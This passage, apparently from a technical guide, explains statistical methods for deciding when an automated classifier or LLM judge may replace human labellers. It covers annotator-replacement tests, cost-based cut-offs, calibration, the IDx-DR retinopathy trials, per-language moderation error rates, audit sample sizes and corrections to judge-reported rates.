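Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that replacing an expert saves more money, so a larger loss of quality is worth accepting. That may suit a researcher with a labelling budget, but in a hospital it would make the test most lenient where the work needs the most expertise, and patients would suffer from the extra errors. They do allow testers to account for the consequences of mistakes and to demand a higher winning rate when the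 stakes are high, and a readiness gate should do both.

In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. But a model could pass on a whole dataset and still be weak on some features. On photographs of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators overall. On individual features, the models passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A gate for a medical classifier would need to test each feature separately.

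The test has a more serious weakness when one label dominates. In one part of a dataset of graded summaries, 89% of the majority labels were the top score. The paper acknowledges that a judge which gave every summary the top score would pass, because it would tie with the annotator on at least 89% of items. It proposes weighting each item by the inverse of how common its label is. If 5% of items are violations, each violation then counts 19 times as much as a harmless item.

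Weighting makes the judge's handling of violations affect the result, but it can't make up for having too few violations in the sample. By the paper's formula, 100 items with five violations carry only as much information as 19 equally weighted items, and the statistical test needs about 30. Testers who care about a rare label have to collect more examples of it.

### Swapping one label in three

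The Alternative Annotator Test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November that needs only three or more human labels per item, whoever gave them. It measures what happens to a panel's agreement when the model takes one person's place:

1. Draw a random sample from the labelled items, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
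2. For each item drawn, pick *k* human labels at random, usually three. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of those labels, again at random, with the model's. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels together (*H*) and for all the mixed panels together (*M*).
5. Add a margin to the difference *M* − *H*.
6. Repeat the process several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero even at the fifth percentile, meaning in about 95% of the repetitions.

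This is a non-inferiority test, and the margin depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = *c* × (*k*₀ ÷ *k*) × (1 − *H*)

The constant *c* is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the testers will accept, and Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. The fraction *k*₀ ÷ *k*, where *k*₀ is the panel size for which the testers chose *c*, adjusts for panel size, because replacing one label in ten changes a panel less than replacing one in three. With panels of three throughout, the fraction is 1. If *c* is 0.1 and human alpha is 0.80, the margin is then 0.02, and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.78. If human alpha is 0.30, the margin is 0.07.

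If a gate allows a panel of two humans and the model to disagree 10% more than an all-human panel, the model can disagree with the humans up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other. The model's limit is higher because only two of the panel's three pairs include it. The 15% figure assumes that the model uses each label about as often as people do.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted less accurate models about 1% of the time. When there were only two labels, it accepted only 82% of the better models even with 200 items, so a gate for a classifier that flags or passes items will probably need a larger sample than the usual advice of 100.

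The team then tested 18 models as judges on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of the 201 judge-dataset combinations (35.3%) passed. With each judge's best prompt, 95 (47.3%) passed. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. People running a gate should choose the prompt first, then test it on items that weren't used to choose it.

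Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating the severity of hate speech, where human alpha was 0.53. About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111, but this figure doesn't measure how many items it takes to show that a judge is poor.

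One dataset of simple photographs also had known correct labels, and the average annotator got 94% of them right. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that passing the test reflects accuracy, at least where people are usually right and no label is rare.

The two annotator tests often disagree. On datasets where both could run, they gave different verdicts in 26 of 94 cases. For a dataset on irony, Omar and colleagues' newer test accepted nine models and the older test accepted none. For a dataset on chatbot safety, the newer test accepted four models and the older one accepted nine. Without known answers, nobody can say which test was right, so testers have to choose one before they see the results.

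Both tests also depend on how good the annotators are. Omar and colleagues' margin grows as people disagree more, so they tested a simulated model that chose labels at random to see whether it would pass. It never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That keeps out random labelling, but an alpha of 0.2 is still very weak agreement to base an automatic decision on.

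### Rare errors and shared mistakes

A judge can match a typical annotator and still make too many serious mistakes. Kappa and alpha treat a missed violation and a false alarm as the same kind of disagreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, the human flagged 50. Suppose one judge flags 20 of those and nothing else, while another flags all 50, plus 70 that the human passed. Both have a kappa of about 0.56, but the first misses 30 harmful answers and the second misses none. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which no measure of agreement captures.

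Small samples make this worse. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 100 posts has about a 90% chance of containing no violations. A classifier could pass an agreement test on such a sample without being shown any of the violations it is meant to catch.

Omar and colleagues' test replaces one of three human labels with the judge's, so the other two annotators can still outvote it. Once a judge passes, an organisation will often replace the whole panel with it. If the panel decided by majority vote, the judge has to be as good as the vote, which is a higher standard than being as good as one voter. A careless annotator also affects only the items they handle, whereas a judge with a blind spot applies it to every item.

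Finally, the judge may share the annotators' mistakes. If neither the annotators nor the judge recognises a coded slur, they agree on every post that contains it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors of this kind. In one of their simulations, the simulated humans tended towards a particular wrong answer on each item. The test accepted every model that was more accurate than the humans when the models shared this tendency, but only 91% of them when they didn't. The effect was small, but it means that a judge can fail the test because it avoids a common human error.

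The test designers reply that many tasks have no better standard for comparison than human judgement. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but no such check exists for whether an answer is helpful or a joke is offensive. Omar and colleagues argue that human judgement defines the correct label in these cases. Individual people also disagree with the majority, so requiring a judge to match the majority every time would be unreasonable. Some of that disagreement comes from questions that have more than one reasonable answer, and no judge could settle those.

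The argument that human judgement defines the correct label is convincing for a task like rating the tone of a restaurant review, but much weaker for a suspicious mammogram, where a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show that all the readers were wrong. Even when human judgement does define the label, the right standard may not be a typical annotator working at normal speed. For example, the correct way to apply a platform's rules is what its policy specialists would decide after careful thought, and ordinary reviewers can misapply them.

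Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that suits this situation. One expert labels a set of items, and the testers compare both the judge and ordinary annotators with the expert's labels. The judge then gets no credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes, unless the expert makes them too. A judge can still look good next to weak annotators, so the testers should also report how often it disagrees with the expert and on which kinds of item.

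## Setting limits on errors

Since measures of agreement don't distinguish missed violations from false alarms, a gate also needs a separate limit on each. The two limits conflict, because raising the operating point reduces false alarms but lets more true cases through. Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 10,000 accounts, 500 of which break its rules:

| Operating point | Violators caught | Violators missed | Innocent accounts flagged |
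|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 475 | 25 | 950 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 75 | 285 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 200 | 38 |

Developers of medical software face the same trade-off. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. RetCAD had a false positive rate of 5.2% and missed 10.6% of the cases that needed referral. IDx-DR missed 0.7% of those cases, but its false positive rate was 31.0%.

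A buyer can't always change this balance. DAIRET, another approved retinopathy system, outputs only yes or no, so a clinic that wanted fewer misses would have no score threshold to adjust. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, DAIRET detected 110 of 185 patients with retinopathy of any severity (59.5%).

Testers can set the limits by calculating an operating point from how serious each type of error is, fixing a minimum performance level in advance (an absolute floor), or requiring the classifier to do at least as well as the current process.

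### Calculating the cut-off from costs

Let *p* be the probability that an account breaks the rules, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform closes the account, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false positive). If it leaves the account open, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Closing is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × C(false positive) < *p* × C(miss)

Solving for *p* gives the rule:

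act when *p* > C(false positive) ÷ (C(false positive) + C(miss))

If a wrongful closure is 20 times as harmful as a missed violation, the cut-off is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 5%, which is why a screening test for a serious disease can reasonably send many healthy people for further checks. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms. It is 91% if a wrongful closure is 10 times as harmful as a missed violation, and 98% if it is 50 times as harmful.

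In the table above, if a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful closure as 20, the strictest operating point produces 200 units from misses and 760 from wrongful closures, 960 in total. If the platform never closed an account, it would miss all 500 violators, for a total of 500 units. The platform would therefore do better without the classifier, unless a still stricter operating point brought the total below 500.

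The rule applies to each account, so some closures can break it even when average precision is high. Suppose the platform closes 900 accounts that each have a 99% chance of being violators and 100 that each have a 70% chance. Overall precision is about 96%, which looks acceptable. But about 30 of the 100 accounts in the second group are innocent. Closing them causes a loss of 600, while stopping the 70 or so violators in that group prevents a loss of only 70.

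Human review adds a third option. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale and reviewers are always right. The platform should then leave an account alone below 10%, where the expected loss from a miss is less than 0.1, close it automatically only above 99.5%, and send everything in between to a reviewer. Reviewers make mistakes, so the real range for review would be narrower, but if the loss from each review is small, using reviewers can still justify a much stricter limit on automatic action than the simple rule gives.

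The cost ratio is a value judgement. Someone whose income depends on an account will probably consider wrongful closure worse than the platform does, and a victim of harassment may consider a miss worse. The platform should at least write down its ratio before it sees the test results, so that it can't choose one afterwards to make the classifier pass.

### Checking calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, and a score of 0.95 may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if about 95% of the items it scores near 0.95 are true cases, and the same holds at other scores. To check this, testers group items by score, label a random sample from each group, and compare the average score with the share of true cases. Here is a made-up result for an overconfident classifier:

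| Score | Average score | Accounts labelled | Violators found | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.66 | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.88 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.97 | 200 | 160 | 80% |

If the platform closed every account scored above 0.95, each closure would have an expected loss of 4 (a 20% chance of a wrongful closure, which has a loss of 20). Leaving the account open would have an expected loss of only 0.8.

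Testers can often correct the scores by fitting a new scale to one set of labelled items and checking it on another. They should check scores near the cut-off most closely. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gap between the scores and the actual share of violators over all items, so it can be small even when the few highest scores are badly wrong. Testers also need a large enough sample. If 95 of 100 labelled accounts are violators, the true share could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

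A classifier calibrated on a test set enriched with violators won't be calibrated on live traffic, where violators are rarer. Suppose a score means a 95% chance that an account is a violator in a test set where half the accounts are. If 1% of live accounts are violators, and both violators and non-violators otherwise resemble those in the test set, the same score means about a 16% chance.

Calibration can also vary between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. One, a toxicity classifier, typically gave harmless test posts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single cut-off of 0.5, it missed 54% of hateful posts in French and wrongly flagged 42% of harmless ones. In Portuguese, it missed 25% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 58% of harmless ones.

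A separate cut-off for each language would even out these errors without making the classifier much better. Given one hateful and one harmless post, the classifier scored the hateful one higher only 53% of the time in French and 62% in Portuguese, compared with 50% for guessing. Calibration changes what a score means but can't help the classifier tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

### The absolute floor in the IDx-DR trial

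Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR against limits they had set in advance. The system examines photographs taken in a primary care clinic and reports whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor reading the images. Its developer, IDx, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on the design.

The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The specificity limit meant that at most 22.5% of healthy patients could get a false alarm. The researchers also set higher goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They treated sensitivity as the safety measure because a missed patient may go untreated, while a false alarm leads to an examination by an eye specialist.

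The goals reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients the researchers expected to enrol. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, trace the thresholds to an FDA-led consultation of experts, but put both at 80%. Subtracting their margins of 5 and 2.5 points gives the same floors as before, 75% and 77.5%. These floors were not obviously too low by the standards of ordinary practice, since earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases when measured against the same grading scale.

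In 2017, ten clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed eyes took the first pictures. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers graded the wider pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company. To find enough true cases, the clinics later sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, and the analysis adjusted specificity for this.

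| | Floor | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These are adjusted figures for the 819 patients with complete results. In the unadjusted figures, the system found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. It passed both floors comfortably. The paper also describes the system as exceeding its goals, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial didn't establish that the true figure is above 85%. Floors and goals are easily confused. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study of another system, says the FDA mandates cut-offs of 85% and 82.5%, although its own sample-size calculation also used a sensitivity floor of 75%.

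The researchers also checked whether missing data could have changed the outcome. Forty patients had no reference grade. Assuming the system was wrong about all of them lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. Both figures still passed. The images from another 33 patients were too poor for a result, and 10 of these patients had the disease.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the decision, 72.7% of positive results and 95.7% of negative results were correct. The agency accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. It limited use to one model of camera, with warnings that clinics should retest or refer any patient who gets no result.

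### Performance after authorisation

IDx-DR gave a result for a smaller share of patients in a German diabetes hospital than in the 2018 trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it there on 875 patients in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, and only 63.4% got a result. Staff could not take usable pictures for 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures for 26.1%. In the 2018 trial, 96.1% of patients with a reference grade got a result, but staff could retake pictures and use pupil-widening eye drops, which nearly a quarter of patients needed. The German study allowed neither retakes nor drops. Its patients who got no result were also much older on average, in their early sixties compared with 46 for those who did.

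When the system did give a result, it matched the ophthalmologist's grade in 54.2% of patients, rated the disease more severe in 41.0%, and rated it less severe in 4.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the trial's because the hospital compared four grades of severity instead of a yes or no, used one ophthalmologist's examination as the reference, and treated patients who needed more advanced diabetes care than those at a typical clinic. For severe retinopathy alone, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity was 90.5%. The study is still good evidence that the trial's result depended on how staff took the pictures, so a gate should limit the share of cases without a result as well as the error rates.

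The reference standard matters as much. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the same IDx-DR software had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The first figure would meet the 2018 goal, but the second would fall below the floor.

### Limits for each group

A classifier's average error rate can meet a limit even when its error rate for one group is far higher. Suppose 95% of a platform's harmless posts are in one language, with a false positive rate of 1%, and 5% are in another, with a rate of 15%. The overall rate is 1.7%, so the classifier meets a limit of 2% even though it wrongly flags more than one in seven harmless posts in the smaller language.

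Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in each language. Their hateful cases contained no slurs or swearing, and their harmless ones, such as posts that quoted an insult to condemn it, looked like hate on the surface. The results below are for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open model that screens text for safety. The last two columns show how well the model and individual native speakers separated hateful from harmless cases, where guessing would score 50%.

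| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Model | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 84% | 99% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 78% | 91% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 59% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 54% | 92% |

Hindi had the lowest false positive rate of all eleven languages. Under a gate that limited only false positives, Hindi speakers would look like the best served, even though the model missed more than three-quarters of the hate in their language. An upgrade can also improve the average while widening the gap between languages. Moving from a smaller version of the model raised the average separation in nine languages from 65% to 81%, but left Hindi at 54% and raised Arabic only from 55% to 59%.

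The test cases were deliberately difficult, and the developers built the model to screen requests to chatbots, so these are not error rates for ordinary social media posts. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety systems. But *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five commercial services also made errors in both directions, each missing veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagging counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

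Error rates can also differ between groups of patients. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports false positive rates of 12% to 16% for people who spoke only English and 28% to 37% for multilingual speakers. A clinic that tested the screening software mainly on people who spoke only English could easily approve it without noticing the higher rate for multilingual speakers.

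Some measured gaps between groups come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the group changed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the model mostly had trouble with a type of language, but people who use that language still lose their posts. Testers therefore need a controlled comparison to find the cause, as well as an uncontrolled comparison on a realistic mix of posts to estimate the harm.

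Small groups are the hardest to test. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. It wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify, and 4 of 46 in English. The 8-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant, but 12 clips are also too few to show that the classifier was fair. Even if it had wrongly flagged none of the 12, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. They found clearer evidence of unequal treatment in the text the classifier read, because it took only a fixed amount from each clip, and this covered less of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one.

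Comparing many small groups creates the opposite problem, because chance alone can make them look different. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and testers check 100 cases per language, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse than the rest, testers need about 200 cases per language, and for a 5-point difference they need about 800. They need that many harmless cases and that many harmful ones.

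A gate can require the upper end of the confidence interval for each group's error rate to be below the limit. This prevents a classifier from passing just because a group was too small to test. If there are too few labels for one language, the platform can collect more, and meanwhile send flags in that language to human reviewers instead of acting on them automatically. Medical developers often lack even the basic data for testing by group. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 approved systems for eye images and found that studies recorded ethnicity for only 21% of the patient groups they tested.

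### Absolute or comparative limits

A poor classifier can pass a comparison with the present process if that process is also poor. If ophthalmologists catch 33% of retinopathy cases, a system that catches 45% is a clear improvement but still misses more than half. Meta's promise that new systems will beat its current ones sets a low standard if the current ones perform badly. Non-inferiority tests can also let standards slip gradually. With a margin of two percentage points, five successive replacements could lower the catch rate from 90% to 80%, even though each is within the margin of the one before.

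An absolute floor prevents this, but it can block an improvement. The 2024 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues tested a version of IDx-DR for a handheld camera that more clinics could afford. This version's sensitivity was 81.5% per patient, compared with 87.2% for the original. Its lower confidence bound was 76.9%, which passed the floor of 75% but would have failed a floor of 80%. Expert readers who saw the same handheld pictures would have failed even the lower floor, since they caught 67.2% of diseased eyes, compared with 79.6% for the software.

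The researchers argue that what matters is how many people with the disease a system finds in the whole population, which is roughly:

share of cases found = sensitivity × share of people with access × share who get a result

The cheaper system does better by this measure if it reaches at least 7% more people. For example, if the original reaches 200 of 1,000 people with retinopathy, it finds about 168 of them. If the cheaper version reaches 300, it finds about 234, although it misses a larger share of the cases it examines.

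This argument is strong where the alternative is no examination. The researchers cite a study in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye examinations. The argument fails if clinics that already have the better camera switch to the cheaper one. The trial did not measure how many more patients the new system would reach, and the system's manufacturer funded the trial. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, though none of those eyes had symptoms of vision loss.

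A comparison has one technical advantage, which is that testers can measure both methods on the same cases against the same labels. An absolute figure depends heavily on the labels. In the 2024 trial, the software's sensitivity per eye was 79.6% when measured against experts who saw the wider pictures and scans, but 97.3% against experts who saw only the handheld pictures. Whoever sets a floor therefore has to specify the reference standard as well as the number. Comparisons with people are still uncommon. Ong and colleagues found them in only 22% of 131 studies.

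A gate can use both kinds of limit, with a fixed limit on errors that would be unacceptable whatever the present process does, and a comparison with that process to make sure nobody ends up worse off. The decision is difficult when a classifier fails the fixed limit but does better than the alternative. There is a reasonable case for allowing it where people would otherwise get nothing, as with patients who never have their eyes examined. The case is much weaker for closing accounts automatically, since a platform can always leave an account open while a person reviews it.

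## Auditing a held-out sample by hand

An error limit is useful only if someone checks whether the classifier stays within it. Auditors can do this by having people label a held-out sample and comparing those labels with the classifier's output.

The auditors first define the population, the set of items the result should apply to. A sample of flagged posts gives the classifier's precision, but only a sample that includes unflagged posts can show what the classifier missed. The auditors also have to choose whether to count posts or views. A platform that wrongly removes a few very popular posts will look better if they count posts than if they count views.

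The auditors then freeze the classifier version and draw items at random from a complete list. They sample at random because the latest 300 flags, though easier to collect, might all come from one spam campaign, and 300 near-copies of a post are hardly more informative than one.

Reviewers label the posts without seeing the classifier's output. If the sample contains only flagged posts, they can guess the output anyway, so it helps to mix in some unflagged ones.

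Finally, the auditors calculate a confidence interval for the error rate and compare its worse end with the limit. Suppose reviewers find that 6 of 300 flagged posts were harmless. The measured precision is 98%, but if the true precision were 96.1%, a sample of 300 would still contain six or fewer errors about 5% of the time. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that precision is at least about 96.1%. The classifier would pass if the limit were 95% but fail if it were 97%.

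### How many items to label

If a share *e* of flags is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random flags is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less when *e* is exactly at the limit, which gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 3 ÷ *e*

With a precision limit of 95%, *e* is 5% and the auditors need 59 items if they find no errors. Each error they find raises that number. The last column below counts harmless items, because the false positive rate is a share of those.

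| Errors found | Precision of at least 95% | Precision of at least 99% | False positive rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 77,500 |

The smallest sample, 59 items, is usually a poor choice because a single error fails the classifier. A classifier with a true precision of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing. With 208 items, the auditors can allow five errors and still show a precision of at least 95%, and the same classifier would pass about 98% of the time.

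Auditors have to choose the sample size before they start. Suppose they plan to pass a classifier if they find no errors in 59 items, but after finding one, they label another 34 and pass it if the total of 93 contains no second error. A classifier with a precision of exactly 95% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance.

People rarely have to read all 30,000 items in the last column. Every false alarm is a flagged item, so the auditors can run the classifier on a little over 30,000 random posts and label only the ones it flags. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, nearly all of the posts are harmless, and their exact number hardly affects the result.

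### Finding the misses

Misses are much harder to audit because they are scattered among the items the classifier did not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 posts, the classifier caught 950 violations and missed 50, which lie among 989,060 unflagged posts. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain 0.05 misses on average, so about 95% of samples would contain none.

Even if a sample of that size contains no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed violations. The auditors could conclude only that sensitivity is at least 24%, although it is really 95%. To show that it is at least 90%, they would need to check about 28,000 unflagged posts and find no misses. They would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 50 missed violations in a sample that large, and would then need a still larger one.

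A more careful reviewer should check every apparent miss. If even one in 1,000 harmless posts were wrongly labeled harmful, those 28,000 posts would yield about 28 false misses and one or two real ones.

Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 9,060 of the unflagged posts have scores just below the operating point and contain 40 of the 50 misses, while the other 980,000 contain 10. If the auditors label one in six of the high-scoring posts (1,510), they should find six or seven misses, which they multiply by six to get an estimate of about 40. Without this reweighting, they would greatly overstate how common misses are among all unflagged posts.

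The low-scoring posts remain a problem. If the auditors label 490 of them, each represents 2,000 posts, so finding one miss would add 2,000 to the estimate. They will almost certainly find none, but that result is compatible with nearly 6,000 misses. Sampling by score works well for violations the classifier nearly caught, but badly for those it gave low scores, such as posts with a coded slur it doesn't recognise. To find these, the auditors can group posts by something the classifier doesn't use, such as user reports or the scores of a very different classifier. Reweighting still works as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample.

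Auditors can also measure misses by planting known violations in the classifier's input and counting how many it flags. If it flags 59 out of 59, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is at least 95%, by the same calculation as for precision. With this method, the auditors don't have to search a million posts for violations.

The result applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. Cases taken from past removals are mostly ones some system already caught, and invented cases may be too obvious. A classifier that uses an account's age or history may also treat a planted post differently from a real one. The platform also has to keep planted posts away from its users. But planting violations takes little work, and auditors can also plant them among the items they give to human reviewers to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

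### Correcting a judge's reported rate

An organisation may want to know how common a problem is, as well as how reliably a judge detects it. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 chatbot answers and flags 14% as harmful. The true share is probably different, because the flags include false alarms and leave out misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Specificity here is one minus the false positive rate:

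true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 14% of answers and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true rate of harmful answers is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. Counting confirms this. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge flags 45 of them and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, a total of 140, or 14%.

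Uncorrected scores can also mislead when a judge measures how often a model is right. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so a model that is right half the time scores 60%. The judge overrates every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks a real difference of 10 points between two models to 6.

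The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from human-labelled items. With *θ* for the true rate, *p* for the flagged share of *n* items, *q*₁ for sensitivity measured on *m*₁ true cases, and *q*₀ for specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless items, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

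The last term is the square of the denominator in the correction. When a judge is only slightly better than guessing, this term is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every other error. Even for the judge in the chatbot example, human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way on the 5% estimate. The margin falls to about 5.2 points if 190 of the 200 labelled answers are harmless, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first, then giving more of the remaining labels to the more common kind and to the kind the judge gets wrong more often.

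In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled ones, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, the organisation could use those labels to estimate the rate directly and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is better. If sensitivity and specificity are both *q*, and the judge can label an unlimited number of items, the corrected judge gives a smaller margin of error only when the true rate lies within this distance of 50%:

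√(1/2 − 1 ÷ (4(2*q* − 1)²))

For a judge with *q* at 90%, the true rate has to be between 17% and 83%. A true rate of 5% requires a *q* of about 96%, and a true rate of 0.1% requires about 99.9%. This is discouraging for gates, which usually guard against rare problems. None of the seven judges the team tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

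Testers who compare two models should also not assume that the judge makes the same errors on both. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from each. If it accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, correcting the second model's score with the judge's error rates on the first gives an estimate of nearly 74%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers to justify using one labelled set for several models, and warns that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

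### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two kinds of label differently. It starts with the judge's rate on all the items and adds the difference between humans and judge on a smaller, human-labelled set:

estimate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled items)

In the chatbot example, the judge flags 14% of all answers. In a random sample of 200, it flags 28 and humans flag 10, which is 9 percentage points fewer. The estimate is therefore 14 − 9 = 5%.

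This works if the labelled items are a random sample of the whole. If the organisation had used an enriched set, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the judge would flag 90 of the first and 10 of the second. The humans and the judge would each flag half the set, so the difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 14%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 5%, because it only requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the enriched set as in the whole. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But sensitivity can change too, for example if the harmful answers in the enriched set are easier to recognise than real ones.

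Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the common practice of checking a judge's agreement with experts and then discarding the experts' labels. In Kim's design, the judge rates every item, experts rate a random subset, and the final estimate uses both sets of ratings. Items that were less likely to be selected for expert rating get more weight, as in the audit of misses. Because the investigators set the selection probabilities, the estimate is sound even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, though it is less precise.

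Kim also gives a way to calculate how many human reviews are necessary. Let *n** be the number an investigator would need without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge rates, and *R*² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions from the judge. Rearranging Kim's formula gives:

human reviews = *N*(1 − *R*²) ÷ (*N*/*n** − *R*²)

With a target of 200, an *R*² of 0.70 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. More judge ratings would hardly help, since the number of human reviews needed can never fall below 200 × 0.30 = 60. The investigator needs a value for *R*² before the main study, usually from a pilot. If that value was optimistic and *R*² turned out to be 0.40, the 65 reviews would be worth only about 106 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

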